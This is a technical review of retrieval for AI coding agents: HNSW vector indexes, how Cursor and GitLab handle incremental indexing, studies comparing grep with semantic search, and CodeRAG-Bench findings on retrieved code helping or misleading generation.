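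The program builds the graph by inserting vectors one at a time. Every vector goes into the bottom layer. A random draw also puts a small share of them, perhaps one in 32, into the layer above, a similar share of those into the next layer, and so on. In each layer, the program links the new vector to a fixed number of close neighbours. The upper layers have few vectors, so their links cover long distances.

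A search then works from the top down:

1. Start at a fixed vector in the top layer and compare the query with each vector it links to.
2. Move to the most similar one and repeat, until no linked vector is more similar than the current one.
3. Drop to the same vector in the layer below and continue from there.
4. In the bottom layer, keep a list of the best vectors found so far, and follow the links of each one on the list. Stop when the best vector still to be explored is worse than everything on the full list.
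5. Return the top k from the list.

The search can miss a good result because it only follows links that look promising. Suppose the bottom layer has five vectors, and the search starts at A, whose similarity to the query is 0.1. A links to B (0.4) and C (0.3). B links to D (0.5), and C links to F (0.9), which is the best match. If the list has room for one vector, the search goes from A to B to D and stops, because D doesn't link to a better match. With room for three, it also keeps C on the list, follows C's link and finds F. A longer list makes the search slower but more accurate, and the developer chooses the length.

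In *CodeNib*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this tradeoff on 100 repository snapshots, with 1,024-number vectors from the smallest Qwen3 model. With a list of 16, HNSW found 97.7% of the true top ten and cut the average search time from 0.91 to 0.027 milliseconds. The links made the index about 7% larger, and building it took 2 seconds instead of 0.006.

HNSW skips 2.3% of neighbours, but this made no practical difference. Exact search found 62% of the files that programmers had to change, and HNSW found the same share on every snapshot. The embedding model's misses are a far bigger problem than the neighbours that HNSW skips.

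The gain in speed didn't matter much either, because a complete query took about 45 milliseconds, most of it spent computing the query's embedding. The collections were small, averaging about 5,600 chunks judging by the size of the index. Scanning a million chunks at the same rate would take about 160 milliseconds on one processor thread, and HNSW starts to be worthwhile at that size. A typical Cursor collection of 12,500 vectors was well below it.

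Cursor may not have used HNSW. Kael's Lab's *How Cursor's Code Embedding Pipeline Works*, an unsigned and therefore weak source, describes turbopuffer as using a cluster-based index. Such an index groups similar vectors in advance and searches only the groups closest to the query. Yu and colleagues tested a simple version that found 96.5% of the true top ten in 0.22 milliseconds when searching a quarter of the groups.

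GitLab's search takes the 64 nearest chunks by default, removes any from files the project has excluded, and returns up to 20 results. According to Artiaga's design document *Semantic Code Search* (2026), it also labels the results as high, medium or low confidence based on how the scores are spread. The thresholds Qin and Xie tried were poor at separating answerable from unanswerable queries, so an agent shouldn't rely much on such a label.

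### Following edits

Programmers change code all day, and re-embedding a whole project after every edit would be far too slow. GitLab's *Code Embeddings* gives a rate of 250 embeddings a minute for its system. At that rate, a million chunks would take almost three days. An indexing system therefore has to detect what changed and re-embed only that.

Cursor found changed files by comparing hashes, short fingerprints that change whenever the content does. In *Securely indexing large codebases*, Stribling describes arranging them in a Merkle tree, where each file has a hash and each folder has a hash calculated from the hashes of everything in it. If a developer edits src/auth/credentials.js, only the hashes of the file, the auth folder, the src folder and the whole project change. Cursor compared the user's tree with the server's copy from the top down and skipped every folder whose hash matched.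 The tree avoids sending every file name and hash each time, which would take about 3.2 megabytes in a project with 50,000 files.

Cursor then cut the changed file into chunks again. It cached each embedding under a hash of the chunk's content. If credentials.js has 20 functions and the developer edited one, the embeddings for 19 chunks are already in the cache and only one chunk needs a new embedding. When a file disappeared from the user's machine, Cursor deleted its entries from the server.

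The cache gives syntactic chunks an advantage that the completion study didn't measure. If a program cuts files at a fixed size, a new line near the top shifts every later boundary, so every later chunk has new content and misses the cache. cAST has a milder form of the problem because lengthening one function can change which neighbours fit together in a chunk.

GitLab also identifies chunks by a hash, but its hash includes the file path. Moving a file to another folder therefore changes the hash of every chunk in it, so GitLab has to embed those chunks again even though the code is the same.

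Yu and colleagues tested whether this kind of reuse gives the same index as a full rebuild. They updated indexes through successive commits (saved changes) in eight repositories, then in eight others. The updated index matched a rebuild for 28 of 31 changes in the first group and 27 of 30 in the second. Updating was typically 25 times faster than rebuilding in the first group and 40 times faster in the second. The mismatches were minor. Some indexes returned a slightly different top ten, and others kept a few documents that a rebuild would have left out, because the two procedures treated certain folders differently.

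### Branches and delays

Programmers often work on a branch, a separate line of changes that they merge into the main version later. Cursor's index followed the files on the user's machine, so Cursor processed a switch to another branch as a batch of edits. The cache meant that switching back took little computation.

GitLab indexes only the default branch, which is usually the main version. A developer working on a branch gets results that leave out their own changes. GitLab's designers considered three remedies:

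- They could index only the files that differ on each branch, which saves space but returns the main version and the branch version of the same file.
- They could store a list of branches with every file, which avoids duplicates but needs updating whenever branches change.
- They could copy the structure that git, the version-control system, uses for its own history. This would be the most accurate option, but they had no clear way to build it.

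An index that follows edits is always a little behind. Cursor synchronized about every five minutes, according to Cursor's *Codebase indexing*, so for a few minutes the agent could get results based on code that the developer had already changed. (The section on old repository code describes what stale chunks do to the code a model writes.)

GitLab's delay instead leaves changed code temporarily missing from semantic search. When someone merges a change, GitLab stores the new chunks and deletes the old ones right away, but it computes the new embeddings from a queue, and semantic search can't return a chunk until it has one. At 250 embeddings a minute, a merge that touches 5,000 chunks would leave some of them out for 20 minutes. Missing code is probably safer than outdated code, since the agent may notice that it found nothing and try grep.

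The longest delay comes when a project is new. Cursor's semantic search didn't work until the index was 80% complete, which took more than four hours for the largest 1% of repositories. Copies of the same codebase within an organization were 92% similar on average, so Cursor began letting new users search a teammate's index while it built their own. This cut the wait to 21 seconds for the largest 1% of repositories, and from 7.9 seconds to about half a second for the median repository.

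A teammate's copy may contain files that the new user isn't allowed to see. Cursor therefore returned a result only if the user's own tree contained the matching hash, which a machine can compute only if it has the file. Files that differed between the two copies were missing from the results until Cursor updated the index.

On GitLab, the first search of a project starts indexing and returns a message to try again in a few minutes. If an agent ran the search, it gets an instruction to use another tool for now, according to GitLab's *Semantic Code Search and Code Embeddings*.

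### What Cursor measured

In November 2025, Heule and colleagues published two kinds of evidence that semantic search made the agent better.

The first came from Cursor Context Bench, a private set of questions about codebases with known answers. Cursor ran each model with grep and the other usual tools, and again with semantic search added. Accuracy was 12.5% higher on average with semantic search. In a chart that turbopuffer reproduces, the gains were 23.5% for Composer, 14.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 11.9% for Grok Code, 8.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.5% for GPT-5.

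These are relative gains. If an agent answered 40% of the questions correctly with grep alone, a 12.5% gain would bring it to 45%, and an agent that started at 80% would reach 90%. Heule and colleagues don't give the starting scores, the number of questions or the margin of error.

Cursor trained Composer, its own model, with semantic search among its tools. Composer's 23.5% gain may therefore partly reflect how much worse it does without a tool it learned to depend on. The other four models, which gained about 10% on average, are a fairer guide.

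Cursor's second kind of evidence was an A/B test with its users. Both groups used the same model, but one group's agent had semantic search and the other's had only tools such as grep. Code retention, meaning how much of the agent's code users kept, was 0.3% higher with semantic search, and 2.6% higher in codebases of 1,000 files or more. Users without semantic search also sent 2.2% more follow-up requests that showed they were dissatisfied.

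Heule and colleagues explain that these effects are smaller because the live test included every request, and many requests don't need a search. If one request in ten depends on finding unfamiliar code, a 3% improvement on those would appear as 0.3% overall. This explanation is plausible, but a gain of 0.3% could also be noise, and we can't tell without the number of users. The result for large codebases is more convincing, because a search tool should help more when there is more code to search.

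The live test deserves more weight than the benchmark, since it measured real work and Cursor had less control over the material. Still, a developer may keep code because it is correct or because nobody has checked it closely.

Cursor had a commercial reason to publish favourable results, because the index distinguished it from rival agents that only had grep. It also chose the benchmark questions itself, and nobody else can run them. Cursor trained the embedding model on its agent sessions, and if some of those sessions came from the benchmark's codebases, the model had an advantage it wouldn't have on new code. Heule and colleagues don't address this. turbopuffer, which sells the database, quotes "up to 23.5%" and the 2.6% for large codebases in its text but shows the 0.3% only in a chart.

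GitHub, which added semantic search to the coding agent of its assistant Copilot in March 2026, reported a smaller gain. *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* reports that the agent finished tasks in 2% less time, with no change in quality. GitHub gives no details of the test either, but such a small gain is unlikely to be exaggerated.

The two companies' results are compatible. Cursor's benchmark consisted of questions about a codebase, and finding the right code sooner helps an agent answer them. On a longer task, an agent with grep can usually find the same code after a few more searches, which takes slightly longer but doesn't change the outcome.

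### Why Cursor dropped the index

Heule and colleagues had called semantic search "currently necessary" for the best results. About eight months later, Cursor removed it and stopped computing embeddings of users' code for search. In Alphayellowcat's forum thread *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, a Cursor employee said that models had become very good at using grep, so semantic search no longer helped "in a meaningful way".

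The removal confused some users. In the thread *Semantic search isn't being used / isn't in agent toolset?*, one user's settings page still showed the codebase as "100% indexed", but the agent listed no semantic search tool. In Umashankar Ullatil's thread *Codebase Indexing not working in v 3.12 onwards*, another user went back to an older version to get indexing working and learned from a reply that Cursor had changed the design on purpose.

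The agent now relies on Instant Grep, a text search with its own index. The index contains no embeddings and stays on the user's machine, where it takes up about half as much space as the source code. It starts from a saved commit and adds the user's latest edits, so it doesn't have the five-minute delay.

A user in Alphayellowcat's thread objected that grep needs a word to start from. Their example was a developer asking about shipping updates without knowing that the code that handles them is called ShippedProcessor. Cursor's staff replied that the agent now tries several likely words at once, lists folders and reads files to narrow the search. This would work for the web shop's login check from the first section, because a model that tries "auth", "password" and "credential" as well as "login" finds verifyCredentials. The same user pointed out that the approach is weaker where a codebase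 names things inconsistently.

Cursor hasn't published the tests behind this decision. It also had reasons other than accuracy to drop the index, since embedding and storing so much code costs money, and some customers don't want their code on another company's servers. The removal therefore shows only that any remaining benefit wasn't enough for Cursor to keep the index, not that semantic search had stopped helping. But the company gave up a feature it had promoted as a major advantage, which is better evidence than another favourable benchmark would have been.

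Cursor's gains also came from models of 2025, and a gain measured against one generation of models may shrink with the next. (The next section compares the two kinds of search in published experiments.)

Other companies have kept building semantic indexes. GitLab marked its design as implemented in June 2026, and in September JetBrains' *Building a RAG Pipeline for Semantic Code Search* (2026) described a new search platform for coding agents. Part of the difference may be where the code is. Cursor's agent usually works beside a full copy of the project, where grep takes a fraction of a second. GitLab also serves chatbots and scripts that may have no local copy and so need some kind of search on the server.

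## SWE-QA and colgrep: semantic search compared with text search in coding agents

Anthropic gave up on an index earlier than Cursor did. Its coding agent, Claude Code, runs in a terminal and finds code with grep, file listings and file reads. Boris Cherny, the lead engineer, said in a 2025 Latent Space podcast interview, *Claude Code*, that very early versions searched an index built with off-the-shelf embeddings from Voyage AI, and that it "worked pretty well". His team then tried several other search tools and settled on letting the model run as many text searches as it needed.

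Cherny's first reason was that this "outperformed everything", though he said the evidence was mostly "vibes", with some internal benchmarks. He also pointed out that an index drifts out of sync with the code, and that it has to be stored somewhere, so a company that sends its code to an indexing provider is exposed if someone hacks the provider. He acknowledged that text search takes more time and tokens.

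The developers of Cline, another coding agent, chose not to build an index for similar reasons. They say that code changes constantly, its parts depend on each other, and it often includes a company's most sensitive property. One of their engineers, who had earlier built a popular open-source RAG project, argues in jxnl.co's *why i stopped using rag for coding agents and you should too* (2025) that the logical structure of code makes it better suited to direct exploration. When a file calls verifyCredentials, for example, grep finds the definition and every other use of that name. An embedding search returns similar functions, which may not include the right one.

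Text search can't follow every connection, though. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (Lin, Zhou et al., 2026) describes a timeout in a configuration file that affects a database connection pool, a circuit breaker and a load balancer, each in a different module. The agent has to find each link with another search, and two runs on the same bug may take different paths.

One argument for an index is that searching it can use fewer tokens than having an agent explore the repository. *SpIDER* (2025) compares OpenHands, a general-purpose agent that explores a repository by itself, with an embedding search that also uses a graph of the code. OpenHands had the highest recall in every programming language, but it used between 223,000 and 600,000 tokens per issue, 2 to 40 times as many as the embedding method. The other argument, raised by a Cursor user, is that grep needs a word to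 start from.

### The SWE-QA comparison

*Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic search and text search on SWE-QA, a set of open-ended questions about well-known Python projects. Two agents answered the same 720 questions about 15 repositories with each of four language models.

The first agent could search a vector index, look up the repository's structure and read files, but it couldn't run grep. The index held chunks of about 500 tokens, embedded with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and each search returned ten chunks.

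The second agent had no index and used grep, file listings and file reads. Its planner could delegate exploration to a sub-agent, a second copy of the same model with its own context, which read the search output and sent back a short report. This was meant to keep irrelevant text out of the planner's context, because a model's accuracy tends to fall as such text accumulates. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex use similar designs.

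Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded every answer against a reference answer, and an answer needed 70 points out of 100 to count as correct. Three software engineers graded a sample of 800 answers, and their majority verdict matched the model's 84% of the time.

| Model | Correct, index | Correct, delegating agent | Cost per correct answer, index | Cost per correct answer, delegating agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
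| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.4% | 42.8% | $0.21 | $0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2% | 44.2% | $1.05 | $1.53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 39.7% | $0.18 | $0.86 |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.8% | 58.2% | $0.01 | $0.29 |

Across all four models, the agent with the index answered 65.2% of the questions correctly, and the delegating agent answered 46.2% correctly. A correct answer cost $0.32 with the index and $0.74 without it. The agent with the index also did better with every model when Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues set the pass mark anywhere from 50 to 90 points.

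About two thirds of the accuracy gap comes from Gemini 3 Flash. The average gap for the other three models is 8.7 points. Gemini 3 Flash was by far the best model with the index, but as a delegating agent it did worse than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It made about 45 tool calls per question when delegating, compared with 9 when it had the index. This looks like a poor fit between this model and the agent framework, and another framework might have produced a much smaller gap.

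### Failures at the hand-off

Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues also used a language model to classify all 1,621 failed answers by cause. Two of the researchers checked 400 cases by hand and mostly agreed with its classifications.

The delegating agent failed 990 times, and 414 of those failures (41.8%) arose at the hand-off between the planner and the sub-agent. In 91% of these cases, the agent still gave a fluent and confident answer, usually about the wrong piece of code. For example, a developer might ask how a web shop validates refunds. The planner passes this on as "find the refund validation", and the sub-agent finds the code that checks the refund form in the browser and reports that it requires an order number. The planner never sees the code, so it has no sign that the real rules are in another file, and it writes a clear explanation of the browser check instead.

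The agent with the index failed 631 times. In 338 of those cases (53.6%), it never found the right code, despite making about 13 tool calls on average. In another 108, it read the right file but misunderstood it. In 14.9% of its failures, it claimed that the code in question didn't exist, compared with 8.5% of the delegating agent's failures.

These counts suggest that delegation hurt results more than grep did. The delegating agent failed to find the right code 242 times, compared with 338 for the agent with the index. Without its 414 hand-off failures, it would have 576 failures, also fewer than the agent with the index. Some of those runs would have failed for another reason, so this doesn't prove that grep alone would have done better. But the study is much stronger evidence against this way of delegating than against text search.

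Including a single agent with grep and no sub-agent would have helped to separate the two effects. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues argue that giving both agents the same tools would turn one design into the other, and that they wanted to compare the two designs as people use them. That is reasonable, but a single agent with grep is close to what Cherny described in 2025, so the study does not test his claim.

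The questions may also favour an index. The original SWE-QA doesn't separate questions that ordinary retrieval can solve from those that need exploration, so a later benchmark, *SWE-QA-Pro* (2026), removes the ones retrieval can solve. It is unclear how many of the 720 questions retrieval can solve.

Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues acknowledge that two other conditions favoured the index. The repositories never changed during the test, so the index was always current. Each question also started a new conversation, so the delegating agent could not benefit from keeping the planner's context clean over a long session, which is the main reason to delegate.

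### colgrep and small models

Giving the same agent different search tools is a cleaner way to compare them. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (Lasbordes, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. The agents had to read a bug report or feature request and name the files that programmers had changed to resolve it. One agent had a read-only terminal with grep and other standard commands, and the other also had colgrep, a semantic search tool.

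colgrep runs entirely on the user's machine, which removes Cherny's worry about an outside provider. It splits files into functions, classes and other units and embeds every token with a model of 17 million parameters. It then ranks the units by MaxSim, the late-interaction score described in the section on LIMIT. The agent writes a query in plain English and can add a text pattern, in which case colgrep ranks only the code that matches the pattern.

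LightOn makes colgrep and employs four of the five researchers, including the tool's developer. They still seem to have treated the grep agent fairly. The small models learned to imitate searches that a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ran with each agent's tools. Reinforcement learning with each set of tools then rewarded one of the small models, Qwen3-1.7B, for naming the right files.

The main measure is file F1, which combines the share of named files that are right (precision) and the share of right files that the agent named (recall):

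F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that names the one correct file and one wrong file has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%. The table shows Qwen3-1.7B's results on Multi-SWE-bench Flash, a set of 300 issues in seven languages other than Python.

| Training | File F1 with grep | File F1 with colgrep | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 29.4 | 17.0 |
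| Imitation | 32.8 | 44.6 | 11.7 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 50.2 | 54.0 | 3.8 |

On SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 Python issues, the fully trained model scored 67.3 with colgrep and 63.8 with grep.

The shrinking difference is probably the most useful result for anyone choosing a tool. An untrained small model is bad at guessing what to search for, and colgrep compensates for much of this. Once training improves the model's guesses, most of colgrep's advantage disappears. Lasbordes and colleagues tested only small models, so it is unclear whether the advantage would disappear entirely with a large one.

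### An example from GitHub's command-line tool

Lasbordes and colleagues give three pairs of searches, one of which shows a way grep can mislead an agent. The issue concerned gh pr checks, a command that lists the automatic checks on a proposed change. When a project had no checks set up, the command sometimes printed nothing and at other times, the user wrote, printed "no open pull requests found". The user suggested a clearer message.

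The grep agent searched for "pr checks" and "no open pull requests". The second search led it to status.go, which prints a similar message for a different command, and it submitted that file. The colgrep agent searched for descriptions such as "gh pr checks command no CI checks" and found the right file, checks.go, on its first turn.

The words the user quoted were real, but they led to the wrong place. A stronger model might have identified status.go as part of another command. The researchers also chose the three examples, and in all of them colgrep succeeds and grep fails.

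### Functions, speed and other languages

The order reverses for functions and classes. On SWE-bench Lite, the fully trained grep agent scored 25.1 for naming the right functions, compared with 9.5 for the colgrep agent. For classes, the scores were 45.1 and 33.1.

Lasbordes and colleagues suggest that exact matching helps distinguish specific functions within the right file. *RepoNav* (2026) starts from the related criticism that search tools usually return a flat list of chunks, which gives an agent little help choosing between candidates once it has reached the right file.

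The reward may also partly explain colgrep's low function score, because it counted only files. In one printed example, the colgrep agent submitted lines 256 to 678 of a file, which earns full marks for the file but covers far more than one function. When the researchers also rewarded finding the right classes and functions, the function score with colgrep rose to 13.8, still well below grep's 25.1. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the larger model that gave the demonstrations, scored 30.5 on functions with colgrep, so a capable model can use the tool precisely.

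On an ordinary processor, the average search session with colgrep took 20.2 seconds, 44% less than the 36.1 seconds with grep, and used 29% fewer tokens. On a graphics processor, the reduction in time was only 11%. A colgrep call takes longer than a grep call, but the agent needs fewer calls and reads less output, and on an ordinary processor nearly all the time is spent running the language model. These times exclude building the index, which was done in advance.

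colgrep also carried over better to programming languages that the small models hadn't seen in training. Lasbordes and colleagues trained all three models on Python examples only and tested them on the other seven languages. Compared with models trained on several languages, file F1 fell by 2.1 points with colgrep and 14.9 with grep. To use grep in Rust or Go, an agent has to know what Rust or Go code looks like. With colgrep, it can describe the behaviour in English and leave the matching to an embedding model that has learned many languages.

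The agent's own searching also improves the results. Lasbordes and colleagues used the whole text of each issue as a single colgrep query and assumed perfect selection of the right files from the top ten results. This scored 59.7 on SWE-bench Lite, while the trained agent scored 67.3, averaging only two searches. The agent's queries were shorter and approached the problem from different angles, so together they found files that one long query missed.

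### Evidence for text search

Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, found the opposite result, but for conversations instead of code. They used 116 questions about long chat histories, such as when a user did something or what they said they preferred. They tested ten combinations of five models and four agent programs: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and a custom one called Chronos. Each agent could search the history either with grep or with a vector index followed by a reranker.

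When the search results were put directly into the model's context, grep scored higher in all ten combinations. The largest difference was 86.2% to 62.9%, and the smallest was 76.7% to 75.0%, or two questions.

The ranking changed when the program wrote the results to a file for the agent to open, and vector search then won in five of the ten combinations. With grep, Codex with GPT-5.4 fell from 93.1% to 55.2%, although the search was the same. The agent program mattered about as much as the search method. Claude Opus 4.6 with grep scored 93.1% in Chronos and 76.7% in Claude Code.

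There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. Chronos gave the model 15 vector search results before it started, even in the runs meant to use only grep. A second experiment also repeated the test with both shorter and full histories, and its full-history results don't match those of the first. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 94.0% with grep, up from 76.7% in the first experiment. In Chronos, grep had beaten vector search by 9.5 points in the first experiment, but vector search led by 2.5 points in the second. Sen and colleagues don't explain the difference.

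They also warn that the findings may not apply to code. The answers to their questions are mostly exact dates, counts and phrases in the text, which suits grep well. Some code searches are similar, such as those for an error message or a function name, but a question like "how does the shop decide who gets a discount?" is quite different.

*SWE-Explore*, which does concern code, also found that agents that explored the code were clearly better at picking out the relevant lines than classical retrieval methods, which search once and return a ranked list. It covered 203 repositories in ten languages. Most modern methods could find the right files, but they differed in how well they found the right lines within them.

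This is a weaker argument against embeddings than it seems. According to *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026), the embedding search in SWE-Explore used static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector wherever it appears and perform far worse than current code models. The labels, which come from agents' successful attempts, also favour methods that search the way those agents did. An agent that can search ten times should beat a program that searches once, so a fairer comparison would use an agent that can run ten semantic searches.

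Grep does well against at least one more elaborate alternative. Lin and colleagues gave the same model to Codex, which searches with grep, and to LocAgent, which navigates a graph of calls and imports. On 274 issues from SWE-bench Lite, Codex's first five guesses included every function that needed changing for 83.2% of the issues, compared with 59.5% for LocAgent. Codex also did much better at function level than the small models, although the two measures aren't directly comparable.

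Lin and colleagues then added comments to the code listing each function's callers, so that ordinary grep results would include them. This raised the figure by 2.2 points and reduced searching by 1.6 rounds, but used about 10% more input tokens. They chose comments because, in a pilot on 20 tasks, the agent rarely used an optional tool for looking up callers and kept running grep. Lasbordes and colleagues saw the same habit in small models that had access to colgrep but hadn't been trained with it. Installing a semantic search tool may therefore achieve little if the agent isn't trained or instructed to call it.

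### When each kind of search works better

If a request contains a name that appears in the code, grep is hard to beat. It finds every occurrence, needs no preparation and always reads the current files. If the name is common, semantic search can still help by ranking the results, since grepping for "user" may return thousands of lines.

Grep has more trouble with a request that names no code, but a language model can often supply the missing names. In an experiment in *Embeddings vs. Grep*, a model guessed identifiers that the code was likely to contain, and the program added them to the query. BM25 over whole files then did as well as an embedding index. This method needs a model call for every query, so it makes most sense for repositories that people rarely search. Coding agents such as Cursor's do something similar when they try several likely words at once.

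How well text search works depends on whether the codebase uses predictable names. Famous open-source projects are the easiest case, because the model may remember them from training. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, agents needed 18 to 43% more actions to answer SWE-QA questions about disguised versions of such projects, and their scores fell by 0.8 to 4.6 points. The drop in scores is small, so the agents mostly made up for the disguise by searching more. But in a company codebase with unpredictable names, such as a refund module called "Boomerang", grep will probably work less well than these benchmarks imply, and semantic search will be more useful.

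Cursor found that semantic search helped more in large codebases, but in the SWE-QA comparison the index's advantage shrank as the repositories grew. The index still led by 13.7 points out of 100 on the largest repository, SymPy, which has about 861,000 lines of Python. The delegating agent scored higher only on Django, by 3 points.

This may be because Cursor's agent had grep as well as the index, while the SWE-QA agent had only the index. In a large repository, many chunks resemble any given question, and an agent without exact matching has no easy way to narrow them down. As far as the published details show, neither test used repositories much larger than a single company team might own, so the results provide little evidence about repositories with tens of millions of lines.

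The cost of building an index hardly matters. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues embedded all 15 repositories for 43 cents, or about 3 cents each. The delegating agent cost 13 cents more per question than the agent with the index, so the index paid for itself with the first question. The work of keeping an index current is a better reason to avoid one, particularly when a team changes the code many times a day. That work is mostly unnecessary for a repository that changes slowly, such as an old release that a support team asks questions about.

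The effect of model strength is the hardest to judge. The colgrep results and Cursor's decision both suggest that semantic search matters less as models get better at text search. But Gemini 3 Flash, which performed best with the index in the SWE-QA comparison, also gained the most from it. None of these experiments used the best models of late 2026, and few tested a strong model in the same agent program with grep, with semantic search, and with both.

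For now, the safest choice where an index is practical is to offer both text and semantic search. In *Embeddings vs. Grep*, merging their rankings beat embeddings alone on 539 held-out queries. Attempts to predict which search would suit each query, and run only that one, did no better than always merging.

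## CodeRAG-Bench: when retrieved documents help a model write code and when they mislead it

After a search puts text into the prompt, the language model still has to use it correctly. The model writes its answer one token at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token from the prompt and what it has written so far, and retrieved code changes these probabilities. Suppose a developer at the web shop asks for a function that cancels an order, and the prompt includes a chunk that calls payments.issueRefund(order, reason). The model becomes far more likely to write issueRefund with those two arguments, although it never saw this code in training. If the chunk comes from an abandoned experiment that calls payments.reverseCharge(order), the model becomes more likely to write reverseCharge for the same reason.

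*CodeRAG-Bench* (Wang, Asai and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a retrieved document misleading a model. The task was to find the values that two data series, s1 and s2, have in common, which takes one line with the Python library pandas. The search returned the documentation of join_segmentations(s1, s2), an image-processing library function whose arguments happen to have the same names, and the model called that function in its answer.

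### What CodeRAG-Bench tested

Wang and colleagues collected about 9,000 Python tasks and 25 million documents of five kinds: solutions to programming exercises, online tutorials, library documentation, Stack Overflow posts, and files from GitHub projects. Models attempted the tasks with no documents, with documents the researchers had chosen as containing what the task needs, and with the top five search results. The researchers ran tests to check whether the code worked.

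The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-3.5-turbo solved on its first attempt. The last row is for GPT-4o, because GPT-3.5-turbo solved almost no GitHub issues. The search used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

| Tasks | No documents | Hand-picked documents | Retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short exercises (HumanEval) | 72.6% | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| Data science (DS-1000) | 43.7% | 42.9% | 36.9% |
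| Code using 79 different libraries (ODEX) | 41.7% | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| Functions in an existing project (RepoEval) | 23.9% | 39.1% | 48.0% |
| GitHub issues (SWE-bench Lite), GPT-4o | 2.3% | 30.7% | 21.0% |

The 91.5% for short exercises is high because the hand-picked document for each exercise was the solution to that exercise. Some models still couldn't reliably copy it. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 rose only from 57.9% to 65.2% with the solution in its prompt. When Wang and colleagues removed the solutions from the collection that the search used, the remaining documents made little difference.

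Retrieval helped most with existing projects and GitHub issues, where the model has to know what other files contain. For data science, even hand-picked documentation did not help. Wang and colleagues suggest that strong models had already memorized common libraries such as pandas. Retrieved documentation lowered the score by seven points. Most of it was probably about the wrong functions, since the search scored only 18 out of 100 (NDCG@10) on these tasks.

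Wang and colleagues tested the idea that models had memorized the common libraries by looking at the ODEX tasks that use the 20 rarest libraries. Hand-picked documentation raised GPT-4o's score on these tasks from 20.7% to 27.6%. This fits the memorization idea, but the gain is probably only two more tasks solved, since every published score for the subset is a multiple of 1/29, which suggests that it has 29 tasks.

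The most useful source depended on the task. On ODEX, GPT-4o scored 44.6% without documents, 49.2% with solutions to exercises and 47.6% with library documentation, but about 40% with Stack Overflow posts or GitHub files. Wang and colleagues think the exercise solutions helped by showing correct uses of a library, even when they solved a different problem. On RepoEval, chunks from the same project raised GPT-4o's score from 32.4% to 62.2%, but adding outside documents to those chunks lowered it to 54.2%.

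### What changes with stronger models

Wang and colleagues also tried five commercial models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ODEX with each source and with all sources mixed. Only three of the 30 combinations of model and source did better than the same model without documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of the five without documents, fell from 57.2% to 39.6% when it received GitHub files. In the failures, they found that models often copied functions from the context, sometimes overwriting the function they were supposed to write. Models also tended to write overcomplicated programs when the prompt contained a lot of other code.

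These models are old. GPT-4o solved 2.3% of the GitHub issues without documents, while the agent in the CORE-Bench experiments solved 73% of a related set by finding and reading code itself. Stronger models also know popular libraries better, so retrieved documentation adds less, but retrieving a private project's code should still help.

### When some of the needed code is missing

Le-Anh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language*, had models write functions for real Python projects. Such a function usually uses other functions, classes and variables from the same project, which the model needs to see. BM25 and an embedding search with UniXcoder both missed 40 to 60% of these dependencies. They missed about two thirds of the variables, such as constants and settings, probably because a line like `MAX_RETRIES = 3` has little in common with a description of the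 function that uses it.

A model given only part of the code it needs often makes up the rest. In one case described by Le-Anh and colleagues, a function had to use the project's FileSystem object to check whether a path existed. The search returned chunks showing the object's isdir and listdir methods but not its exists method. The model called filesystem.isfile, which is a plausible name given isdir, but the object has no such method and the program crashed. In another case, the search missed a helper that checks whether a value is a usable string, so the model wrote its own check and got it wrong.

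Le-Anh and colleagues therefore built a system, Hydra, that looks for what the new function will call. It lists everything defined in the same file and in the files it imports, and a small trained model judges whether the new function is likely to use each item. Hydra then adds the five most similar pieces of code from a BM25 search, which often show how to use these items. On RepoExec, a benchmark of 355 functions, GPT-4.1 mini solved 21.6% without any code from the project and 43.6% with Hydra. On the larger benchmark DevEval, it went from 19.7% to 31.9%. An older method that searches repeatedly, RepoCoder, scored 17.5% there, which is worse than no retrieval at all. (Le-Anh and colleagues also found whole functions much better to retrieve than fixed-size pieces, the opposite of what Wu and colleagues found for completing lines.)

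It is harder to say how much of Hydra's gain comes from finding the right dependencies. On RepoExec, its dependency finder alone retrieved 92% of them, compared with 54% for BM25. But the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose only from 20.8% to 22.0%, or to 23.3% with the similar code added. Small models seem to fail for many other reasons. Hydra may also have less of an advantage in practice, because the benchmarks ask for one function in a file from a finished project, and the file's import lines probably still lead to what the function needs. A developer writing something new may not have imported those files yet.

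### Helpful, neutral and harmful chunks

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact-driven Context Filtering For Cross-file Code Completion*, measured the effect of each retrieved chunk separately. They took code with a missing part, for which they knew the right completion, and computed how likely the model was to write it with and without the chunk. If L is the logarithm of that probability, the chunk's score is

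score = (L with chunk − L without chunk) / |L without chunk|

(The published formula lacks the absolute value, which would reverse the labels.)

Suppose the right completion has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 without the chunk. The product is 0.1, so L is −2.30. A chunk that shows the correct function name might raise the middle probability to 0.8, which makes L −1.61 and the score +30%. A chunk with a similar but wrong name might lower it to 0.3, which makes L −2.59 and the score −12%. Li and colleagues call a chunk positive above +10%, negative below −5% and neutral in between.

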